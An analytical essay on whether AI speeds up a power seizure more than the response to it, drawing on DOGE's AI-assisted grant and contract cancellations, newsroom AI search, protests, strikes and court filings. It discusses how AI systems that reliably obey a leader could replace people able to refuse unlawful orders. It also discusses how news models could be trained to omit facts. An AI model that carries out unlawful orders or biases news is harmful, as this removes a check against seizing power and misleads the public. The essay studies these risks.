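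Nobody seems to have measured how much time ChatGPT saved. As a rough estimate, one person spending five minutes on each of the 1,400 descriptions would have finished in about three working weeks, and ten people could have finished in two days. Officials probably saved much more time by skipping the procedures that Congress had set. Grant proposals to the endowment normally go through peer review, staff recommendations and a council of outside experts before the chair decides. The law also provides for checking individual grants afterwards, but it doesn't let a new administration revoke them wholesale because it dislikes the projects.

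In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) ruled the grant terminations unlawful on 7 May 2026, thirteen months after they happened. She had temporarily blocked them in 2025, but the final ruling came a week after one plaintiff, a writer, would have finished a year-long grant.

The haste helped the plaintiffs. Emails, spreadsheets and testimony showed that DOGE officials, who had no legal authority over the grants, had effectively decided which ones to end. Government lawyers argued that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing, but McMahon answered that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument", Collins (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. The labelling errors made the government look careless,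 but better AI would not have fixed the constitutional problem, because even with a perfect list, officials would still have been ending grants because of the views they associated with them.

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer with no experience of health care or government quickly built an AI tool to find contracts the department could cancel. It flagged more than 2,000, but ProPublica found that it also valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. The model was given only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, usually the first few pages. The engineer told ProPublica that the department's staff later corrected the errors. If so, checking took up some of the time saved on reading.

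Lawmakers then had trouble finding out which contracts the department had cancelled. Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than were on the lists the department had given them, according to ProPublica. The tool may not have chosen all of them. But the episode shows that officials can act faster than they keep records, which delays the first step of a response, finding out what happened.

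There is less evidence about matching records and choosing whom to investigate. Rozenshtein mentions software from the company Palantir that connects databases across dozens of agencies, and FBI algorithms that rate thousands of calls to its tip line each day. These examples concern the volume of information processed and don't show how much sooner an investigator acts on any one person. He also describes a hypothetical system that would find everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically start enforcement against them.

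### What a seizer still needs people for

Even if the president in the invented case finishes all the paperwork in an afternoon, soldiers still have to keep the legislators out of their chamber and hold key buildings. AI can help plan this, but it doesn't get the soldiers there any faster, and they can still change their minds when they arrive.

The president also needs recognition. Army units elsewhere, regional governors, banks and foreign governments have to decide whether to treat the new orders as valid. They can decide quickly if they think the president has already won, as in Hadshar's example of the single battalion. AI-written propaganda could help create that impression. Rozenshtein imagines a president in 2027 who responds to a scandal by flooding social media with messages tailored to each reader. But a general deciding whom to obey will probably call other generals rather than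 look at social media, and people can stop believing that the president has won as quickly as they started.

The people whom AI has not replaced, including those who run the AI, could still block a seizure. If an unlawful order goes to a thousand clerks, each with a one in ten chance of refusing, about 900 will carry it out and the order will mostly work. If AI has replaced the clerks, but the order has to pass through ten engineers who each have the same chance of refusing and can each block it, it will get through only about 35 percent of the time. In this case, automation makes the seizure faster but also more likely to fail.

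The president can make it less fragile by choosing engineers for their loyalty or ensuring that no single person can block an order. Both take preparation and require telling more people what the system is for. DOGE avoided one possible source of refusal when it used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. Someone at DOGE still had to set up the model, but Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have stopped this use because the model is openly available.

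Mistakes could also hurt someone seizing power more than they hurt an ordinary administration. An agency can reinstate a contract it cancelled by mistake, but a president who uses a similar tool to choose which officials to dismiss could lose supporters on the first day or leave opponents in important posts. Courts can exploit such mistakes too, but only while officials still obey them. The scholars and writers who sued over their grants faced a government that sent lawyers to argue its case, whereas a president who has already decided to ignore the judge doesn't need records that will hold up in court.

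### How much automation the argument needs

In today's partly automated governments, AI can speed up research, sorting and drafting, but it does much less to reduce the need to persuade soldiers and senior officials. The cases from 2025 and 2026 don't support the worked example's tenfold speed-up of staff work. If AI made that work only twice as fast for both sides, the seizure would take 5.5 days and the response 6.5. The seizer's lead would be one day instead of almost two.

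A leader could do without other people's consent only if AI had taken over most of the work of armies and agencies and reliably obeyed that leader. LawAI describes a possible version of this in the civil service, where the president commands "loyal robotic bureaucrats" instead of a fragmented workforce with its own motives. The leader would then spend almost no time persuading people. Engineers would still have to maintain the machines, but if AI did most of that work too, few people could stop an order by refusing it.

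AI could make a power seizure easier well before full automation, because some jobs matter far more than others. Alpha Group was a tiny part of the Soviet armed forces, but its refusal was enough to stop the coup. If a future government automated only the few units that guard the capital, someone seizing power could avoid such a refusal while most soldiers and clerks were still human. But a government could also automate nearly all of its office work and leave a president as dependent on the army as before. In the invented case, that president could rewrite every agency's instructions by Saturday morning but still have to spend the rest of the weekend looking for a commander willing to lock the legislature's doors.

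## Journalists and opposition movements

While the president spends the weekend looking for a commander, a reporter may be trying to learn what the president ordered on Friday. The reporter has to find the order and check that it is genuine. Enough readers then have to believe the story, and some of them have to act on it. So far AI has helped most with the search.

### Searching records

An ordinary search tool matches exact words. A reporter who searches for "ignore the legislature" would miss a memo telling staff to leave letters from legislative committees unanswered and forward them to the president's office. Hagar et al. (2025) describe semantic search, which matches meanings. Software cuts the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It also converts the reporter's question into numbers and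 returns the passages whose numbers are closest. A language model can then read those passages and write an answer.

AI can also turn scans and recordings into searchable text. Zach Seward, who leads AI projects at the New York Times, says in WAN-IFRA's *Divining data* (2025) that the newest models are much better at this, even with handwritten notes. His team mostly helps reporters who have tens of thousands of documents or hundreds of hours of video, more than anyone could review unaided.

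The largest recent test came on 30 January 2026, when the US Justice Department announced the release of its records on the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The New York Times counted roughly three million pages, 1.1 million emails and 200,000 images and videos. Someone reading a page a minute for eight hours a day would need 17 years to read the pages. The newspaper built an AI agent that answered reporters' questions about the records within minutes, pointed to the documents it had used and compared its findings with what the paper already knew.

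Reviewing the material still took far longer than that. Two weeks after the release, about 24 Times journalists had read about 3 percent of it, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*. At that rate, the whole collection would take them well over a year. The agent let reporters go straight to the pages most likely to matter instead of reading in order.

The reporters also had time to prepare. Gretel Kahn interviewed editors at five news organisations for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford. Before the release, the Times drew up a list of about 30 names and key questions, and the Guardian wrote a strategy document and gave each reporter search tasks. Kirsten Danis of the Times said the hard part was finding things nobody knew to look for. A reporter who has never heard of the Friday order has the same difficulty and probably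 doesn't have the documents.

Newsrooms searched the files with custom software, but one of the biggest stories came from a BBC listener who searched for initials, shortened names and places. She found an email in which Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, appeared to share confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy. She described her search on BBC radio on 9 February, ten days after the release. Police arrested Mountbatten-Windsor on 19 February on suspicion of misconduct in public office.

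News organisations rarely publish how many hours a tool has saved, but the amount of reading it removes gives some idea. According to CNTI's *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism*, a review of 44 studies, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution used machine learning to narrow over 100,000 regulatory documents down to roughly 6,000 that probably contained evidence of doctors' sexual misconduct. If each document took ten minutes to read, this would cut the reading time from almost 17,000 hours to 1,000.

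Reporters also use these tools on tight deadlines. *WSJPT* (Sloan, 2026) quotes an account of how Wall Street Journal reporters covering breaking news had a language model summarise every page of every document they had taken from a county website. The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI use* reports that five winners and three finalists of the 2026 prizes disclosed using AI, a record, and that they used it mainly to search large sets of documents faster.

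### Watching for changes

Governments sometimes publish a rule and then quietly edit it. Fairly simple software can catch this by saving a copy of the page every day and marking the lines that have changed. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *APS AI Tracker* does this for the statements that Australian government agencies must publish about their use of AI. It had recorded 436 changes across 112 statements since November 2025, according to the school's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*. A language model could also judge which changes matter, so that reporters could skip trivial ones such as punctuation fixes.

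Someone who knows that AI will read a document can write it accordingly. Bloomberg Law's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that investors use AI to compare companies' filings from one year to the next, and that some companies have started wording theirs so that the models miss or play down unwelcome information. A president's lawyers could do the same with a published order. They could also keep the instructions to an agency's AI models off public websites, so a daily comparison would find nothing.

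Legislators are easier to track because they do much of their work in public. In California, the news organisation CalMatters runs a database called Digital Democracy, which covers every word in public hearings, every vote and every donation. GIJN's *Tips for Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing* describes how it works. AI transcribes the hearings and staff correct the names. A separate model then looks for patterns, such as a legislator voting against the interests of a major donor, and sends them to reporters as possible stories. The first suggestions were boring, so editors told the developers what counted as news, and the developers retrained the model.

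The model detected that some legislators avoided voting "no" on controversial bills by not voting at all, which let the bills die without anybody taking the blame. Reporters then spent months investigating, and their story changed how legislators behaved. CalMatters (2024) reported that an earlier review of the same database had covered more than a million votes. No reporter could have gone through that many by hand, but somebody still had to find out why the legislators were abstaining. A months-long investigation is acceptable for a bad habit in a legislature but would be much too slow for responding to a self-coup.

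Satellite images can reveal things that no official has written down. A reporter marks examples of what to look for, trains a model on them and runs it over a much larger area. beSpacific's *Geospatial AI is reinventing the rainforest beat* describes how the Venezuelan journalist Joseph Poliszuk searched for illegal mines this way in more than 50 million hectares of rainforest. When the New York Times searched southern Gaza for craters left by 2,000-pound bombs, its tool flagged more than 1,600 possible craters. Reporters checked each one, threw out shadows and water towers, measured the rest and were left with 208, according to the newspaper's account quoted in Cabinets of Wisdom's *AI useful as tool to detect patterns but humans must verify results*.

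### Checking that it is true

CNTI concludes that AI cannot yet replace the central work of investigative reporting, partly because AI works from existing data and much of what investigators look for is not in digital form. Reporters still have to persuade frightened officials to talk, for example.

*How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025) gives an unusually full account of an Associated Press (AP) investigation into how American technology companies helped build China's police surveillance. AP reporters and freelance partners had tens of thousands of documents, including more than 20,000 leaked emails from a Chinese surveillance company. They used a language model to search the leaked documents, The Decoder notes, but the investigation still took three years. Reporters looked up phone numbers in the leaks and compared the contents with public records, and three outside experts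 judged the classified documents authentic. Reporters also spoke to more than 100 sources, many of them afraid. At times, Chinese police tracked the reporters down and took them in for questioning.

A Reuters investigation in Syria also relied on witnesses. The Assad government had secretly moved thousands of bodies from one mass grave to another in the desert, and reporters found the second site by talking to drivers, soldiers, mechanics and diggers who had taken part, according to the James Hutton Institute's *How the Hutton's Centre for Forensic Soil Science contributed*. More than 500 satellite images then helped show the size of the site. Cyprus Mail's *Forensic evidence points to Assad government's secret transfer of bodies across Syria* (2025) explains that drone photographs provided a further check, because the soil around the new trenches had changed colour. The transfers had ended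 in 2021. After the story came out, the new Syrian government put the site under guard and opened a criminal investigation, according to L'Orient Today's *Assad-era mass grave revealed, criminal investigation opens*.

These investigations uncovered things that governments had hidden for years. The Friday order should be quicker to confirm, since every agency has received it and a reporter needs perhaps two officials willing to say so. Suppose finding the order takes two days and confirming it takes one. If AI makes finding it ten times faster, the story takes 1.2 days instead of three, and one full day of that is still spent getting officials to confirm the order.

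Automation inside the government could lengthen that last day. If the president's office sends the order to AI models instead of clerks, fewer people will know about it or be able to confirm it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that replacing government employees with AI could reduce transparency because AI may have no good system for reporting wrongdoing.

### Getting people to believe it

People may disbelieve a story even when it is true and well checked. Since 2018, researchers have used the term *liar's dividend* for one version of this, in which a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this as a standard feature of modern conflict, but also says that the methods of denial are older than AI. Governments were calling real photographs staged long before AI could generate images.

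AI may have made such denials easier to believe. In the experiment reported in *Synthetic Realities* (2026), people who watched a mix of real and AI-generated videos correctly identified the real ones only 64 percent of the time. They knew some of the clips were AI-generated, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be at home. But people following a political crisis online would also know that fakes were circulating.

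Something similar happened in Minneapolis in January 2026, after federal agents shot and killed two residents, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Although verified video of the clashes existed, fake videos and images circulated, and many people dismissed some of the real footage as AI-generated, according to The New York Times' *ICE shootings have exposed how AI is deepening America's political crisis*. Somebody used AI to make real footage of Pretti clearer and more dramatic, and the resulting picture was widely shared. Other people then used it to discredit the authentic evidence, according to WITNESS's *It's getting harder but not impossible to film, verify and preserve* (2026). Even so, Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS, which helps people use video to document abuses, took the case as proof that video can still show what is real.

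Even the tools for spotting fakes can add to the confusion. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) discusses a picture that was presented as a technical analysis of a photo from Iran. Few readers could tell a genuine analysis from a fake one.

Nobody seems to have measured how long AI-made falsehoods delay recognition of a real event. The closest evidence concerns reach. Brittani Kollar of the media literacy project MediaWise told DW that fact checks tend to reach fewer people than the false posts they correct, and that viral fakes can drown out real videos. Some of the doubters would also have rejected the evidence anyway. Better proof would probably not have persuaded the pro-government voices who dismissed a verified video of an Iranian protester sitting in front of armed police, an episode described in Metodo Viral's *AI-Fueled Disinformation*.

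False reports are sometimes corrected quickly. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) says that in May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market before officials confirmed that nothing had happened. But people trusted those officials to report accurately on their own building. In a self-coup, the officials with the best information may be the ones lying, and people only have to believe a denial from the president's office for a few days.

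General disbelief can hurt the president too. A small force that has seized the capital depends on everyone else thinking it has won, and a video of soldiers inside the legislature is less useful if viewers assume AI made it. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* describes a photo of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, posted on Truth Social, that was hard to believe because of earlier AI-manipulated posts. Doubt probably still helps the president on balance, because doubtful people tend to wait and the president's opponents need them to act.

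### Hadshar on losing sight of events

Hadshar had similar difficulties in mind when she said that a majority might fail to stop a power seizure because it didn't understand what was happening. She does not think this is inevitable. She expects AI to make finding and checking facts much easier, and ordinary people to become better at it than they would be without AI, but she worries that other things will improve faster.

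Companies and armies may have stronger reasons to pay for AI that does research or fights wars than for AI that helps the public make sense of events. In that case the world would change before people had the tools to follow it. The powerful would have better models and far more data, and if they had the money to run millions of copies of an AI analyst, they could understand events almost at once. They might also interfere deliberately, for instance by training the AI models that people rely on for news to leave things out. Many people still get their news from established outlets, but Hadshar expects that to change as the amount of information grows. She is less concerned about the general public than about groups whose judgement other people depend on, such as journalists and the Supreme Court.

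The evidence on unequal tools is mixed. One private individual used AI to make more than 8,100 Epstein files from an earlier release searchable, according to 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files*. So individuals can already build good search tools. Access to data is a bigger problem, because a better model doesn't help journalists analyze data they can't get. On 4 April 2026, the satellite company Planet Labs said it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding region at the US government's request, according to Shakil (2026) in Reuters. Journalists had used such images to conclude that an American missile had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, killing about 175 people, according to Storybench's *Satellite companies block journalists' access to images from the Iran War*.

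Deliberate confusion is harder to prove because it looks like incompetence. The Justice Department released the Epstein files weeks after Congress's deadline, and CJR's *In DOJ's Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal* (2026) suggests that the release's failures may have been deliberate. Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, said he hoped the department's efforts would bring closure. Whatever the intention, a government can bury what it has to disclose in three million pages. AI search makes this less effective than it used to be, but reporters have more trouble when a government discloses nothing.

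Hadshar also thinks control over what people believe matters more when the world changes slowly, because gaining power that way takes time. That seems right for biased news assistants, which would need years to shift a country's opinions. With the Friday order, though, the president only has to keep people unsure until Monday whether anything has happened, which doesn't require changing their politics.

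### Why protest depends on expectations

Even people who know about the order and believe the story may stay at home. One person outside the legislature is easy to arrest, while a hundred thousand are very hard to remove. Each person therefore has a reason to join only if others will, and has to guess whether they will.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a simple model of this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a crowd of a hundred people, each person will join a protest once a certain number of others have. One person needs nobody, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all hundred join. If the person who needed one other instead needs two, nobody follows the first person and the protest ends with one participant. The two crowds have almost identical opinions, but an observer who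 saw only the results would think their opinions were very different.

Real crowds are less fragile, since many people have similar thresholds and don't join one at a time. But the model explains why protests are so hard to predict, and why beliefs about turnout can matter as much as anger. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran added that people under a repressive government hide their opinions, so each opponent may think they are nearly alone. He argued that this is why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised even the people who took part.

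Expecting a higher turnout doesn't always make people more likely to protest. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and colleagues (2019) asked students in Hong Kong how many of their fellow students they expected at a pro-democracy march in July 2016, then told some of the students how many actually planned to go. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, apparently because they felt less needed. The march was an annual event and fairly safe, and safety in numbers probably matters more at protests where the police may shoot.

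AI can affect both what people expect and how fast they get information. It can translate an appeal into ten languages or explain an obscure order in a paragraph, but it can also produce fake crowds. *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests* (Tariq, 2025) reported that AI-generated videos of mass protests spread online in August 2025, while real protests were taking place. A fake crowd might bring out people who would otherwise have stayed at home, or embarrass a movement when nobody turns up. Doubt about real footage is more clearly harmful. In Granovetter's example, the protest also ends with one participant if the second person sees a video of the first and decides it's fake.

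### Kenya and Nepal

In Kenya, opponents of a bill to raise taxes began large street protests in Nairobi on 18 June 2024. On 25 June parliament passed the bill, and protesters broke into its building. President William Ruto announced the next day that he would not sign the bill. The protesters had forced him to back down in eight days, and dozens of people had died.

Kenyan developers used ChatGPT's technology to build chatbots, including one that answered questions about the bill and another that described corruption cases involving politicians. A finance bill is long and dull, so a chatbot that can tell a shopkeeper how it would affect the price of nappies saves some work. But volunteers also explained and translated the bill themselves. The protesters organised on TikTok, WhatsApp and X, talked over a walkie-talkie app during marches, and shared phone numbers so that people could flood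 legislators with messages. Nobody seems to have shown that the chatbots made the protests start sooner or grow larger.

Events in Nepal moved even faster. On 4 September 2025 the government ordered 26 social media platforms blocked, amid widespread anger about corruption and the luxurious lives of politicians' children. Young people protested on 8 September, and security forces killed 19 of them. The government lifted the ban that night, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

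Protesters then had to agree on whom they wanted in charge. Many of them debated this on Discord, a chat platform popular with video game players, in a group with more than 100,000 members. They held polls and settled on Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. The army and the president also took part in the negotiations, and Karki became interim prime minister on 12 September, three days after the resignation. The online debate and polls would have worked in much the same way without AI.

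Both cases show that people can coordinate within days when they are angry enough. This supports the optimist's premise that human decisions can be quick, but it is weak evidence that AI makes them quicker. Neither movement faced a self-coup by a government with obedient AI, and both began after the government had publicly announced what it was doing. People in Nepal knew about the ban because their apps had stopped working, so reporters did not have to prove it.

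Governments can also shut down the platforms that journalists and opposition movements rely on. This backfired in Nepal, but Iran had more success at hiding events. After an uprising began there in December 2025, the government blocked most Western media and imposed a near-total communications blackout, which CJR called the longest in history. A president who planned to issue the order on Friday could also cut the networks that day, although the banks, the police and the president's own supporters use them too.

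### Surveillance of protest

Governments also use AI to respond to protests. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, matched more than 9,000 reports of unrest in China with almost three million government contracts from the 2010s and found that local authorities bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area.

Police buy more of the technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would not show whether it worked. The researchers instead used the weather, because more people protest on fine days and police cannot control that. Good weather increased unrest less in areas that had bought more facial recognition, which suggests that the technology kept people at home. The counts of unrest came from news reports, so they would leave out protests that nobody was able to cover. The country studied also already had a large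 police force and no independent courts, and a democracy that bought the same cameras might not get the same result.

Facial recognition probably deters protest mainly by making people afraid of what happens afterwards. Police can film a crowd and visit the people in it a week later. In Granovetter's example, if that fear makes each person want one more companion, the person who would have started alone now waits for somebody else, so nobody starts.

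The AP's investigation in China describes a more ambitious system, meant to stop people before they gather. Police software combines messages, payments, flights, DNA samples and water use to identify people it rates as suspicious, Kang reports. Tens of thousands of people tagged as troublemakers cannot leave their province, and some cannot leave their homes, according to the AP report in Fortune (2025). The AP's evidence is newer and more detailed than that of Beraja and colleagues. It describes how the surveillance works and whom it harms, but doesn't include an estimate of how many protests the system has prevented.

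Surveillance could help a president a great deal in a fast self-coup, because the government can collect the information years in advance. By Friday evening the president's staff might already have a list of the people most likely to organise a march. AI does not make the arrests, though. If 2,000 police officers can each detain five people a day, they can detain 10,000 a day, which is enough for the organisers but not for a crowd of 300,000. The president would therefore need to stop the protest while it was still small, which would be harder if its members could act without leaders.

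The same surveillance slows reporters down, since an official who knows that the government reads phone records will hesitate to call one. AI also helps reporters a little. CNTI describes journalists in East Africa who use AI to analyse data and disguise identities so that they expose themselves less. It also describes Venezuelan news presenters who appear as AI avatars so that the government cannot identify them, although avatars don't protect the officials who leak stories.

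### Strikes

A strike can stop a power seizure without anyone confronting soldiers. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. The lawful government fled and called a general strike. Trains stopped running, and much of the city lost gas, water and electricity. Officials at the central bank refused to give Kapp money. He gave up after four days.

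Hadshar argues that strikes like this will become impossible at a late stage of automation. People without jobs have no work to withhold, she told 80,000 Hours, and a government funded by AI companies instead of taxes on wages can ignore their unhappiness. She agreed that manual labour may first become more valuable for a while, because AI can replace office workers before it can replace people who work with their hands. During that time, electricians and train drivers would have more power over a government than they have now, and she suggested using that power to strengthen institutions.

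How soon strikes lose their force therefore depends much more on which jobs AI takes over than on how many. Of the people who resisted in 1920, AI today comes closest to replacing the bank officials who refused to pay out money, since paying out money on instructions is office work. A government could automate that and still be unable to run a railway during a strike. Even if machines ran the trains and power stations, a strike would still work if the maintenance workers were able and willing to shut the machines down. It would fail once the president could replace those workers too, or once so few remained that the president could choose each one for loyalty.

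The president would also need replacements for the strikers in place before the strike began. The Kapp Putsch lasted four days, and even with very good AI, nobody can install a driverless railway over a weekend. Unions that called a strike on Saturday morning could still shut down the country by Monday if their members were ready to walk out. Members would find out whether others were ready much as workers did in 1920, by asking each other.

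## Courts: faster filing and slower deciding

A judge can't do anything about the Friday order until somebody sues, whereas a union can call a strike on its own. AI shortens the early steps of a lawsuit much more than the late ones.

| Step | What has to happen | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Find a plaintiff | Lawyers find someone whom the order has harmed and who will sue | Faster search, but the person still has to agree |
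| Gather evidence | They obtain the order and statements from witnesses | Faster reading, but witnesses still have to come forward |
| Draft | They research the law and write the complaint | A large saving, minus the time for checking |
| File | They send the papers and the court assigns a judge | Almost nothing, since online filing takes minutes |
| Hear the other side | The government's lawyers reply | Faster writing, but the judge sets the deadline |
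| Rule | The judge reads the papers and decides | Faster reading, if the judge trusts a summary |
| Appeal | Higher judges go through the last two steps again | The same as for the first judge |
| Secure compliance | Officials do what the judge ordered | Very little |

The first step, finding a plaintiff, can be hard. US federal courts hear cases only from plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, so a citizen who is only outraged by the Friday order can't sue. A hospital could sue if an agency stopped a payment that the legislature had approved. AI might find that hospital in the payment records within minutes, but its managers would still have to decide whether to sue the government that funds it.

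### Temporary orders and habeas corpus

A full lawsuit can take years, so judges can grant *interim relief*, a temporary order that halts an action until they decide the case. In US federal courts, the people asking for it generally have to show that they will probably win, that without it they will suffer harm a later ruling can't repair, and that the order would be fair to the other side and good for the public. In an emergency, a judge can issue a restraining order before hearing from the government, usually for no more than 14 days, and hear the government's side afterward. Even without AI, this can make the response weeks faster.

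However, the court's order may protect only the people who sued. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally cannot block a policy for people who did not sue. If the hospital won on Saturday, agencies could keep applying the president's order to other hospitals unless lawyers brought a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position.

*Habeas corpus* is a petition for a judge to rule on whether a detention is lawful. The government has to justify holding the person or let them go. This would matter in a power seizure because the president might arrest opposition leaders on the first night.

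In *The Hidden Costs of Habeas Delay*, Falkoff (2012) argued that judges have a duty to decide habeas petitions promptly because petitioners want their freedom rather than money. After analysing more than 200,000 petitions, Falkoff concluded that delay was already widespread and growing, with some petitions undecided for years. This was long before anyone could draft a petition with a chatbot.

### The surge in detention petitions

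US courts have recently received far more urgent cases about immigration detention. Detained immigrants used to file a few hundred habeas petitions a year. They have filed more than 97,000 since January 2025, according to a Justice Department memo described in CBS News' *Inundated by thousands of ICE detainee lawsuits, DOJ directs non-immigration attorneys* (2026).

The dispute is about a 1996 law that requires officials to detain immigrants who are "seeking admission" and aren't clearly entitled to it. Earlier administrations, including Trump's first, applied it to people who had recently crossed the border. Since July 2025 the government has applied it to almost everyone in the country without legal status, however long ago they arrived, as Roll Call's *Trump’s immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026) explains. They no longer get a bond hearing, where an immigration judge can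 release someone who is neither dangerous nor likely to flee. For many, a habeas petition became the only realistic way to get out of detention.

The government argues that someone who entered without permission has never been admitted, so the duty to detain them applies even if they have lived in the country for twenty years. "We are applying the law as written," a Homeland Security spokesperson told ProPublica in February 2026. The Fifth and Eighth Circuits have accepted this reading, and nine other federal appeals courts have rejected it. Judge Joseph Bianco, writing for one of the nine, reasoned that Congress would not have made such a radical change so indirectly.

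Attorney General Todd Blanche goes further and calls many of the petitions frivolous. In the November 2026 memo, he blamed the surge partly on immigration lawyers trying to thwart the president, and complained that courts had set unworkable procedures. In *266. The Attorney General Jumps the Shark (Again)*, the law professor Steve Vladeck (2026) replied that the petitions are succeeding at a remarkable rate and that the administration's own policy provoked them. Vladeck is more convincing here, because a petition can hardly be frivolous if it relies on a reading of the law that nine appeals courts accept. The government's reading, which two others accept, isn't frivolous either.

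The Supreme Court agreed on 1 October 2026 to settle the question. The case concerns Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who entered the United States in 2005 and whom the government detained in 2025. The justices will probably rule by the summer of 2027, about two years after the policy began. If they side with the government, the judges who released people fastest will have been wrong.

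### How much AI contributed to the surge

The timing suggests that AI had little to do with the rise in immigration detention petitions. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but federal courts still handled only 222 of these petitions in 2024, according to *The Habeas Rabbit* (2026), an article about software for preparing them. The number passed 8,000 in 2025, after the policy changed. Weekly filings peaked in February 2026 and began to slow in April, according to *Tracking the Rise of Immigration-Related Habeas Corpus Cases* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026), although AI models kept improving and spreading. Meanwhile the number of people in immigration detention rose from around 40,000 when Trump took office to more than 70,000 in early 2026.

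People also organised to file more petitions. Lawyers and activists set up "habeas projects" to file on behalf of detainees (Dhenin, 2026, *Lawyers Are Building a New Infrastructure to Fight Trump’s Deportation Machine*). Others taught detainees at Adelanto, in California, to challenge their own detention (Barajas, 2026, *Lawyers are teaching immigrants at Adelanto how to challenge their own detentions*).

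Software can shorten a lot of the fiddly work in preparing a petition. The lawyer has to find out which district the client is in today, whether courts there expect the petition to name the prison warden or the regional immigration director, and how long the client has been in custody across several transfers. Naming the wrong official can get the petition dismissed. Some courts also expect detainees to ask for a bond hearing first, even if they are sure to lose. The Habeas Rabbit prototype looks up these details and produces a Word document with the right names and citations.

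DetentionHelp is a free tool for detainees without a lawyer. Users answer up to 20 questions to find out whether it can help them, and it assembles a packet ready to file. Neither task requires a language model. In any case, three nonprofits launched it only on 22 September 2026, according to Human Rights First's *Immigrant Rights Groups Launch DetentionHelp, a Free Tool*, seven months after filings peaked. One Afghan detainee in Mississippi wrote his petition by hand.

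There is better evidence that AI has increased other kinds of federal lawsuits. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. The share of cases in which someone had no lawyer was about 11 percent for two decades, then rose to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The increase came from plaintiffs without lawyers, not defendants. It was largest in categories where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights, and almost absent in patent cases and others that need sustained expertise.

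To find out whether AI was writing the complaints, Shah and Levy collected 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. For each one, they picked a random day, then a random case from that day, and ran its first document through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms seem to be rare. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026. With a sample of 200, the true figure for early 2026 could be between about 13 and 24 percent.

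The sample behind the 18 percent figure includes complaints by lawyers, so the figure is not the share of self-filed lawsuits that AI wrote. The sample comes from a public archive to which lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute most of the documents, so it underrepresents self-filed complaints. AI use among those complaints may be higher than 18 percent.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase in lawsuits. Everyone with an internet connection got access to each new model at the same time, so there is no comparison group without AI. Their main evidence is that a share that had barely moved in twenty years rose soon after the tools appeared, in nearly every state. They did not measure AI use in detention petitions. They set out to exclude habeas cases, although their list of case types includes petitions by detained immigrants. In that list, more than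 half of these petitioners had no lawyer even before AI.

A surge in immigration lawsuits in Vermont shows how AI can help produce such increases. Applicants for green cards and other immigration benefits can ask a federal judge to order the immigration agency to decide a delayed application. Members of online groups shared instructions for filing these suits in Vermont, where the court was fast. One guide on Reddit recommended having Microsoft's Copilot write the petition and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Self-filed cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in the 2024 fiscal year.

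But the same AI tools were available to detained immigrants in 2024, when they filed only 222 petitions nationwide. Most did not need to file, because they could still ask for bond. AI may have helped lawyers and detainees file faster once the policy changed, and some of the 97,000 petitions might not have been filed without it, but nobody has measured how many.

### What happened after people filed

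AI doesn't seem to have shortened lawsuits, though courts have handled more work in about the same time. Shah and Levy found that about the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as before the pandemic. By the second quarter of 2025, these cases generated 23.3 docket entries (motions, replies, orders and anything else on the court's record) each in their first 180 days, up from 16.9. Cases in which both sides had lawyers also generated more entries, up from 18.2 to 22.5.

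The additional complaints don't seem to have won more often either. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints that people had written without a lawyer or a standard court form. Complaints with strong signs cited more legal authorities, but judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest. This is consistent with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes changed little overall. Cohen-Sasson estimates that only about 14 percent of these complaints were AI-drafted, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by only about one point. The study doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse, since people with weak cases may be more likely to use it because lawyers turn them down.

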